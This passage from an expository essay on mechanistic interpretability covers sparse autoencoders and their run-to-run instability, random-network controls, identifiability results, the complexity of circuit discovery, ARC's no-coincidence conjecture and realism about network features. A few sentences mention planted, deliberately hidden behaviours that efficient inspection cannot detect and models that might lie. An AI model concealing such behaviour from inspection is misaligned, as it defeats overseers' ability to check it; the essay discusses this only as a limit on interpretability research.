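Here σ is a function that sets negative values to 0, and each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two constants b to minimise the average, over many activations, of

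‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + |z<sub>2</sub>| + … + |z<sub>K</sub>|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Developers usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths. Suppose h is feature 1 at strength 1, and an entry points in the right direction. With λ = 0.2, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. To avoid this shrinkage, the popular TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

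The formula doesn't include what the model does with h afterwards, so an SAE could get a low score with directions the model never uses, as long as they rebuild the activations from a few entries at a time. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that a trained SAE is evidence of a sparse basis (a set of directions) that fits the data well, but that claiming to have found a unique set of concepts requires more evidence.

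### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and its features cannot be divided further. Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would produce such a set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let people check that a model will never lie.

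To test uniqueness, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less).

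Only about 30% of entries were shared between SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on part of the open model Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with about 33,000 entries trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42%. To see whether the unshared entries would turn up in further runs, the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of one SAE's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

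At least some of the unshared entries were more than noise. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. Its closest match in the other SAE activated on fragments of words. Someone who trained only that other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the country-name entry was missing.

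The amount of disagreement depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs trained with the strength penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of entries shared when they used this older design and smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it, which counts against the hope of reaching the true list by building larger SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

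### Larger dictionaries and combined features

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If an entry improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Entries that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information already there, so they were used to replace the similar entries in the smaller SAE. Many entries of both kinds turned up, which means that the smaller SAEs were incomplete and that the larger ones used part of their extra capacity to represent the same information differently.

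Some of the replacements resembled several smaller entries at once, which the training objective can cause. If a model represents three colours and three shapes along six directions at right angles, an SAE with six entries encodes a blue square as "blue" at strength 1 plus "square" at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with nine entries can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" entry points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ for the same reconstruction. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the model uses six directions.

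To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke an entry for "Einstein" into parts that they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the entry's direction is close to a sum of other meaningful directions. But a meta-SAE has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as any other SAE, so the result does not show whether the model combines those parts or treats Einstein as a single item. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

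A related problem makes the labels unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words that start with S that fails to activate on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of the first entry's direction. The sum of entries still rebuilds the activation, with one fewer active entry. But anyone who used the first entry to detect words starting with S would miss some of them.

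If an SAE's dictionary were large enough to have one entry for every activation in its training data, it would be a lookup table. The SAE could reconstruct each activation from a single entry, but the entries would be no easier to understand than the data.

### Interpretable features in random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found apparent activity in the fish's brain related to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With a false positive rate of 5%, for example, 1,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 50 apparent discoveries.

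Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They replaced all the weights of the language model BERT with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Although this network had learned nothing, a probe could still predict from its activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. Presumably the activations still contained some information about which words were in the sentence, and a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review.

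SAEs can also produce plausible results on random networks, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with randomised weights. A separate language model then described each sampled entry based on texts that activated it. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the entry. In many settings, these scores and several measures of reconstruction were similar for random and trained models. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the description scores fell to about chance.

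The control suggests that the interpretable entries come from the input. A random network with fixed weights starts from the same vector every time it receives the token "lion", so an SAE can find a direction for "lion" and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues also built a toy version to illustrate how a random network could preserve sparse structure already present in its input. They passed three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network. On this view the SAE has made no mistake, since the information is there, but it isn't a concept that the network has learned.

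Similar scores for trained and random models do not prove that the entries in trained models are spurious. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activate each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better when the models were small. In a study of chess-playing models, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

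Both groups therefore recommend comparing results with those from a randomised copy of the network, much like the control for alignment maps. Méloux and colleagues show that, for probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Yet they consider it a very weak test, because it does not solve the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit one network. Heap and colleagues' comparison can show that a score is uninformative, but not which of two high-scoring dictionaries is right.

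### Unstable entries in a stable region

When an entry does not reappear in a second run, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have described the same part of the activation space with different directions. Two SAEs could find the same plane but list different pairs of directions in it, just as rotated axes fitted the photographs equally well in the example of position and brightness.

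In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose's figure was much lower, at 30%, but they used a larger model and dictionary and also required the encoder directions to match.

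Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable entries affected both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones. This held even though they deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries activate less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable entries mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable entries, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles.

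Together, the unstable entries from one run occupied a region of the space that closely matched those from other runs. However, this region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable entries. Two random subspaces, each with 60% of the dimensions, would capture about 60% of each other's variation, so some agreement would be expected by chance.

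If the model uses the whole plane, and later layers treat no direction in it as special, then no axes are the true ones, and two SAEs that choose different axes are both right about the plane. But the same instability can arise when there are true axes. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from features they had chosen, some of them confined to a small subspace. The SAEs recovered that subspace but not the individual features. We therefore cannot tell from unstable entries alone whether a real model has true axes.

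They also pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, so stability need not reduce accuracy much, at least in this model.

### When a dictionary is unique

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when different training runs must agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same strengths for each activation, up to the order and sign of the entries. They include strengths as a separate requirement because, as they prove, two equally accurate encoders can activate different entries of the same dictionary.

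The three directions in two dimensions show how this can happen. Since they add up to zero, φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> = −φ<sub>3</sub>. If strengths can be negative, the activation (0.5, 0.87) could be either features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, or feature 3 at strength −1, and measuring the activation further cannot show which.

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from signal processing. For a dictionary matrix D whose columns have length 1, it requires some δ below 1 such that

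(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Combining entries must roughly preserve the length of the list of strengths, so the entries cannot cancel or reinforce one another too much. The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of a given size, which is too many to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for entries that are active in either of two activations from the actual data.

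In the example, if only one feature is present at a time, two activations together involve at most two features. The squared length then changes by at most half, so δ = 0.5 is enough. If two features can be present at once, two activations together may involve all three. For z = (1, 1, 1), ‖z‖² = 3 but ‖Dz‖² = 0, so no δ below 1 works.

The main theorem applies to two SAEs that meet this condition, have dictionaries of the same size, and have low reconstruction error. If the data is also varied enough, which requires, for instance, that no two entries are always active together, then the two dictionaries and their strengths must be nearly the same. With everything else fixed, the difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

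On artificial data, two runs of an SAE redesigned along these lines activated almost the same entries, with an overlap of 99.7%, against 11% for a standard TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia 160M, allowing negative strengths raised the overlap from 40% to 63%. The version that had done best on the artificial data rebuilt Pythia's activations most accurately, but its overlap was only 38%, which Nelson and colleagues attribute mainly to difficulties in training it.

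A more drastic approach is to change the language model. Miller and colleagues (2026), as described by Barez and colleagues, train a model further together with its SAE and push the dictionary's directions closer to right angles with one another, so that each activation has a unique description. The altered model may then use the features found, but this doesn't show whether the original model did.

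### Why agreement between runs is not enough

If a method reliably recovers a model's true directions, its runs have to agree with one another. If every run found each true direction to within 20°, any two runs would be within 40° of each other, which is inside the usual cut-off of about 46° for a match. So when two runs have no matching entries for some part of the space, at least one of them has missed the true directions there. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues call stability across runs a prerequisite, and researchers can measure it without knowing the true directions. Where the model uses a whole plane rather than individual directions, the runs need to agree only on the plane.

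Agreement between runs doesn't establish that the features are the ones the model uses, because all the runs share the same objective and may produce the same error. In the example of colours and shapes, every SAE with nine entries might learn the same nine combinations even though the model uses six directions. The identifiability theorem does not exclude this, since its conditions concern the dictionary and the data, not how later layers use the activations.

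Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. An earlier study matched features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a published collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE, so some of the matches may have come from the shared starting weights.

To establish more than a direction's stability, researchers have to examine whether and how the model uses it. In the colour example, they could change the activation along "blue" alone and see whether the later layers respond the same way for squares and circles.

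### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, and researchers call the remainder "dark matter". Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as the dictionary grows, but that a curve that levels off above zero fits the trend best. Extrapolating the curve suggests that no SAE of practical size would explain the activations completely.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this remainder into parts. Some of the error comes from features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest has a linear part, which a linear formula can predict from the original activation, and a nonlinear part, which it cannot. A large fraction of the total error was linearly predictable, which would be surprising if the remainder were random noise.

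The nonlinear part was harder for a new SAE to learn than the linear part, and linear formulas predicted its size less accurately. The paper infers that it contains a smaller share of linear features missing from the dictionary. Leaving out the nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives evidence that some of the linearly predictable part of SAE error consists of missing features. It compares Gemma Scope's SAEs, which cover text of all kinds, with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The general SAEs had apparently missed linear structure that an SAE can capture when trained on the right data.

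There is good reason to believe that current dictionaries omit features, especially ones that matter only in specialised texts. This doesn't justify believing that omitted features account for all of the reconstruction error. Suppose a model stores some quantity as a position on a circle, and an SAE represents it with ten entries spaced 36° apart, one active at a time. A point halfway between two entries is 18° from each, and the SAE misses about 10% of the point's squared length. With 100 entries, the largest error falls to about 0.1%. The model still has only one circular variable, and describing it as such would be much shorter than either dictionary, even though each enlargement adds entries and reduces the error as if the list were nearing completion.

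The nonlinear remainder may contain curves like this, or it may come partly from the SAE's simple encoder, which can assign poor strengths to the right directions even when they are in the dictionary. Either way, the remainder would not be evidence of further features like those in the dictionary.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong linear hypothesis says that a model represents everything as directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning people could understand. If this is true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model. Barez and colleagues cite Smith (2024) for the objection that features may not always exist as represented objects and may sometimes emerge from the circuits instead.

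One reason for doubt is that there is no obvious list of simple concepts for the directions to match. The concept "dog" can be divided into breeds such as greyhounds and terriers, and nothing about dogs determines whether a model should have one direction for all dogs, one for each breed, or both. Programs also use internal quantities that don't represent anything in their input. A program that repeats a step seven times needs a counter, and a researcher who tried to label the counter by looking at the texts that activate it would probably fail, because its meaning depends on its role in the program.

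The more radical objection, which Daniel Dennett argued for in *Styles of Mental Representation*, is that a system can follow a rule without representing it. If following a rule always required consulting an inner statement of it, consulting that statement would require a further rule, and so on without end. At some point the system must be built to act in a certain way. In the two-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers, the rule is in the weights and the way they connect the units, and no activation stands for "return the larger". Similarly, a chess program may choose a move after searching thousands of positions without storing a reason for the choice anywhere.

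Labelling a feature can also leave unexplained how the model computes it. If we find a direction for Arabic text, we know the form in which the model stores the result, but not whether it identified the text by its alphabet or its grammar.

One argument for the strong hypothesis is that a network can easily use variables stored along directions. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which amounts to measuring the activation along one direction, so a variable stored that way is available in a single step. Most other formats take extra computation to decode. Training might therefore lead networks to use directions wherever they suffice, and superposition would provide room for enough of them.

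The defender can also say that the failed tests are evidence against SAEs, not against features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to an objective with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve. A true list of features could exist even if this kind of training seldom finds it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the entries that did reappear contained most of what mattered to GPT-2's predictions.

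Dennett's argument requires the defender to make a small concession, that a list of features would not by itself describe the whole model. The list would cover the variables the model computes, and circuits would supply the rules that connect them. In the small network, the two variables are the first number and the excess of the second, and both correspond to directions. The defender still has to account for variables that models store on curves. One could widen "feature" to include curves and other shapes, as Barez and colleagues do. But SAEs list directions, so failing to find a suitable one would then be little evidence about whether the feature exists.

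The weaker version is more plausible, and it is enough for many uses of SAEs. A researcher who finds a direction for some concept can test it whether or not the rest of the dictionary is complete. But the weaker version would not support the plan to enumerate every feature and confirm that a model will never lie. Even if the list were complete and had no entry for lying, the model's circuits might still produce lies from other variables, just as the small network returns the larger number without representing which one is larger.

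## Structure that exists but cannot feasibly be found

A calculation can prove that 15 has factors without finding them. If an odd number N is prime, 2<sup>N−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal the factors 3 and 5. A computer can run the same test on a 600-digit number almost instantly. But if that number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer in a feasible time. Anyone given the two primes can check them with one multiplication.

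A network may have a compact underlying structure that nobody could feasibly find. Even a researcher who guessed the right circuit might be unable to confirm that it always agrees with the full network. For example, a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> cases to test.

### Measuring difficulty

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For 100 neurons, a method whose steps grow with the square of the size takes about 10,000 steps. Testing every subset takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, and each extra neuron doubles that number. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

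A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this number have a factor other than 1 with fewer than 200 digits?" is in NP because the factor itself is the proof. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, partly because decades of searching have not found one.

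Two further classes matter for circuits. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> covers questions of the form "is there an X that works for every Y?", where even a correct X may be hard to check. #P covers counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a problem has.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many of the questions researchers ask about circuits by computational difficulty. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of language models. Their main example is the question of whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network when everything else is deleted. The table gives some of their results.

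| Question | For a given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of limited size reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Would deleting some small set of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every small deletion from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
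| Which circuit works but fails without one known neuron? | Polynomial time | Open |

Anyone can check a proposed circuit on a single input by counting its neurons and running it, but checking it for all inputs requires showing that no input makes the circuit and the network disagree. This difference may help explain why circuits that pass tests on one dataset sometimes fail on other data.

Finding a small circuit is intractable even in a shallow network. Adolfi and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. These results rely on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

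The last row of the table concerns the quasi-minimal circuit, a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot do without. Suppose a researcher lists a network's 1,000 neurons in any order and deletes them one by one. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at some point a single deletion breaks a working circuit. To find such a point, the researcher tests the circuit with the first 500 neurons deleted. If it works, there is a breaking point later in the list, and if it fails, there is one earlier. About ten such tests, each halving the range left to search, are enough to find one. But the resulting circuit might have 900 neurons, most of them unnecessary. The search is easy because the circuit does not have to be small, whereas a compact ground does.

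Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, is suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why its results are often useful but larger than necessary.

### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness result means that no efficient method works on every network, including networks that training would never produce. Many large NP-hard problems are easy in practice. For example, the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete, but programs often solve large cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit questions into satisfiability problems and use these programs.

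They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it because current methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence covers only current methods, and a better one might still exploit some regularity of trained networks that nobody has noticed. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. For example, Gurnee and colleagues explained line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku without showing that their set of components was the smallest possible.

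Deliberately hidden structure is harder to find. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites cryptographic results showing that some planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient inspection.

### Coincidences and reasons

The number e begins 2.718281828, with the block 1828 twice in a row. The fraction 1/7 begins 0.142857142857, with the block 142857 twice in a row. Only the repetition in 1/7 has a known reason. In long division by 7, each remainder determines the next digit and the next remainder. There are only six possible remainders other than 0, so one must soon recur, and from then on the digits repeat forever.

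The number e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row, but the next four digits are 4590. The chance that four random digits match the four before them is 1 in 10,000, but people would have been just as struck by a repetition elsewhere in e or in another famous number. With so many opportunities, an occasional match needs no special explanation.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though the reason need not be a proof. For example, 13 of the primes below 100 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. This imbalance, called Chebyshev's bias, persists in a certain sense among larger primes. Mathematicians can prove it only by assuming strong versions of the unproved Riemann hypothesis, but they have a good informal explanation. Roughly, the two groups balance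 when powers of primes are counted along with the primes. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3.

Arguments like this often assume that two quantities are unrelated unless there is an argument that they are related. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this the presumption of independence. A coincidence is outrageous if it would be extremely unlikely under that presumption.

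### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. In 2025 Eric Neyman stated a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each has 3n wires carrying binary digits. ARC suggests building a random one from n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned wires and transforms their digits in one of the 40,320 reversible ways, also chosen at random.

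A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

1. For every C that has P, there is a π of polynomial length in the size of C for which V outputs 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V outputs 1.

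Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs (2<sup>40</sup>) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, the output for each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance (2<sup>−20</sup>) of also ending in 20 zeros. The expected number of such outputs is about a million, and the chance that there are none is about e<sup>−1,048,576</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>455,000</sup>. There are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> circuits of this size, so probably none of them has P by chance.

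Some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every digit has P because it turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has a similar explanation.

V does not have to check proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n digits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Only 2<sup>n</sup> relevant inputs to the scrambled part remain, and each has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of giving n final zeros, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having P. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and it will probably accept many that don't. The second condition allows this because circuits of this kind are rare among random ones.

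If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. One input is enough to prove that a circuit lacks P, but there seems to be no equally short way to prove in general that a circuit has it.

The conjecture is a formal statement related to the claim that every regularity has a ground. The total ground of P is the circuit, which V already receives, so the advice has to identify what in the circuit makes P unsurprising. The conjecture allows the advice to be longer than the circuit, although ARC suspects that roughly the same length would be enough. A proof of the conjecture would therefore establish that a checkable reason exists, but not that it is compact or that anyone could find it.

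### Reasons for and against believing it

The main argument for the conjecture comes from the calculation for P. If a property is too unlikely to arise by chance in any circuit, then circuits that have it should contain something that explains it. ARC's researchers also report, in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that they sampled small circuits with P and found an obvious structural reason for it, though larger circuits may be different.

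Critics in that discussion objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC's researchers replied that a heuristic argument can count as a reason, but one critic expected any system of heuristic arguments to have gaps of its own. Critics also objected that often the only way to learn what a simple program does is to run it. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no reason beyond the steps themselves. ARC's Jacob Hilton replied that the principle does not cover such cases. Suppose ten binary digits can specify a statement, and each statement has a 1% chance of being true. About ten of the 1,024 statements will be true by chance, and none of them needs a reason. P is rare enough to avoid this problem.

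One of ARC's researchers acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The informal notes *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle should hold for many roughly compressible systems but not in general. That might be enough for networks whose training favours compact procedures.

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every V that meets the second condition misses some circuit with P. A commenter pointed out that describing a family of circuits and proving that they all have P would not achieve this, because the proof could serve as the advice. An indirect argument could still show that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one. The conjecture could also turn out to be uninteresting. ARC dropped an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a verifier could run the circuit on a few inputs without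 needing an explanation.

Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the first condition covers every circuit with P, so a few exceptions that training would never produce could refute it.

### Progress since 2025

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks. They use a standard approximation to show that very wide random networks with tanh units give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. With ordinary ReLU units, the outputs become more alike as layers are added, so a shared pattern is less surprising.

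Their proposed property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. This is not rare as stated. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of the networks have the property by chance, because there are 2<sup>n</sup> such inputs and each has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of an all-negative output. If only half the entries had to be negative, the absence of such an output would be a real coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

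The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on estimating a network's average output. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Someone who knows this structure needs about three million samples to estimate that chance, while someone who only watches the detector needs about 10<sup>18</sup>.

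ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly its weights, that would let a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The program must reason from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Someone who samples 100 random inputs and gets an output of 1 each time concludes that the network nearly always outputs 1. ARC describes this as inferring that there is a reason without learning what it is.

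These explanations may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A commenter asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation of a model's success. Someone on ARC's side replied that an explanation would have to include facts the model had learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Such an explanation could exist for a network that has no compact ground.

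Finding the explanation is a further problem. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls it a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plans. ARC now hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. This could also help against deliberate concealment, because an observer might record structure before anyone hides it. But the result might be impossible to check later. For example, if a training program tries many sets of weights and keeps one with an unusual average, an observer can record this, but someone who receives only the weights has to trust the observer's record.

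By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method for random multilayer perceptrons that can outperform sampling. It had made much less progress on explaining structure that training adds. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's personal overview, ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the programme.

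### What to believe when a search fails

Let p be the probability, before a search, that a behaviour has a compact ground, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the search would find such a ground if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.6, this is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

Nobody knows d for a real model, and tests with planted mechanisms or goals may give a wrong estimate of it. Knowing how many suitable circuits a network contains would help, since a search is more likely to find one if there are many, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting them is intractable.

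The detection rate also changes as searches fail. If each search independently had a 60% chance of success, a second failure would lower the probability from 0.29 to about 0.14. But suppose that half of all compact grounds are easy to find, with a detection rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a rate of 25%. The average is still 60%, and one failure still lowers the probability to 0.29. But any compact ground that exists after that failure is probably a hard one, so a second failure lowers the probability only to 0.22. If someone has hidden the structure so well that d is practically 0, a failed search provides practically no evidence against it. As with the parts of Mumford's particles, no number of failed searches completely rules out a compact ground.

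The value of p matters just as much, and it can come from evidence other than the search. Someone who knows that a network's answers came from coin tosses should start with p close to 0. For a network that has learned modular addition, success on unseen pairs and a fall in measured complexity during training both support a high p. If this evidence justifies a p of 0.95, the same failed search with a 60% detection rate only lowers the probability to 0.88, so it is still reasonable to believe in a compact mechanism that nobody has found.

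## Explanation, intervention and agreement between models as reasons for belief

Physicists believed in atoms long before anyone could make an image of one, and philosophers still argue about what justified that belief. People who believe in features and mechanisms inside neural networks give reasons similar to those given for atoms: the structure explains what a model does, researchers can use it to change what the model does, and separately trained models seem to contain the same structure. If these are good reasons, it can be reasonable to believe in a mechanism before a search has found it.

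### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are approximately true and that the unobserved things they mention exist. Hilary Putnam argued that on any other view, the success of science would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the argument in steps that come down to three premises:

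1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena.
2. It would be a miracle if theories that were far from the truth did this.
3. A straightforward explanation of the success is better than a miraculous coincidence.

Realists conclude that our best theories are roughly true and that electrons, for example, are real. They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever account would best explain the evidence if it were true.

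The premise about miracles faces a statistical objection. Suppose that only 1% of proposed theories are roughly true, that all the true ones predict well, and that 5% of the false ones also predict well by luck. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 true ones and 495 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory has only a 17% chance of being true. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2016 that a field's overall record matters too. If 60% of its theories succeed, and 5% of false theories still succeed by luck, then about 58% must be true, and a successful theory has a 96% chance of being true. Nobody knows the comparable success rate for explanations of neural networks, partly because researchers tend to publish the cases in which their methods worked.

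Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, instead attributed the success of surviving theories to selection, since scientists abandon theories that predict badly. This explanation applies even more clearly to a network, because training changes any weights that lead to bad predictions. Realists answer that selection explains why a theory passed earlier tests, but not why it passes new ones. For example, training a network on 30% of the pairs in modular addition does not by itself explain why it gets nearly all the other pairs right.

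### What counts as observable in a network

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are true. A physicist can use the theory of electrons while believing only that it is empirically adequate. For van Fraassen, something is observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses from the right place. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them up close, but electrons are not, because people can at best see the tracks they leave.

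This line is harder to locate in a network. A stored weight is physically something like a pattern of electric charge, which nobody can see, but weights are also numbers. In principle, people with enough paper and time could write them all down and calculate every activation by hand, including those that would follow an intervention. If that makes the numbers observable, then the weights of a commercial model are like Jupiter's moons. Outsiders can't see them from where they are, but the company's staff can.

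A constructive empiricist could then believe a great deal about the inside of a network. For example, if the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters implies only facts about activations and the results of interventions, then empirical adequacy is enough to make it true. They can still doubt that "a count" is the only correct way to group the activations.

### The best of a bad lot

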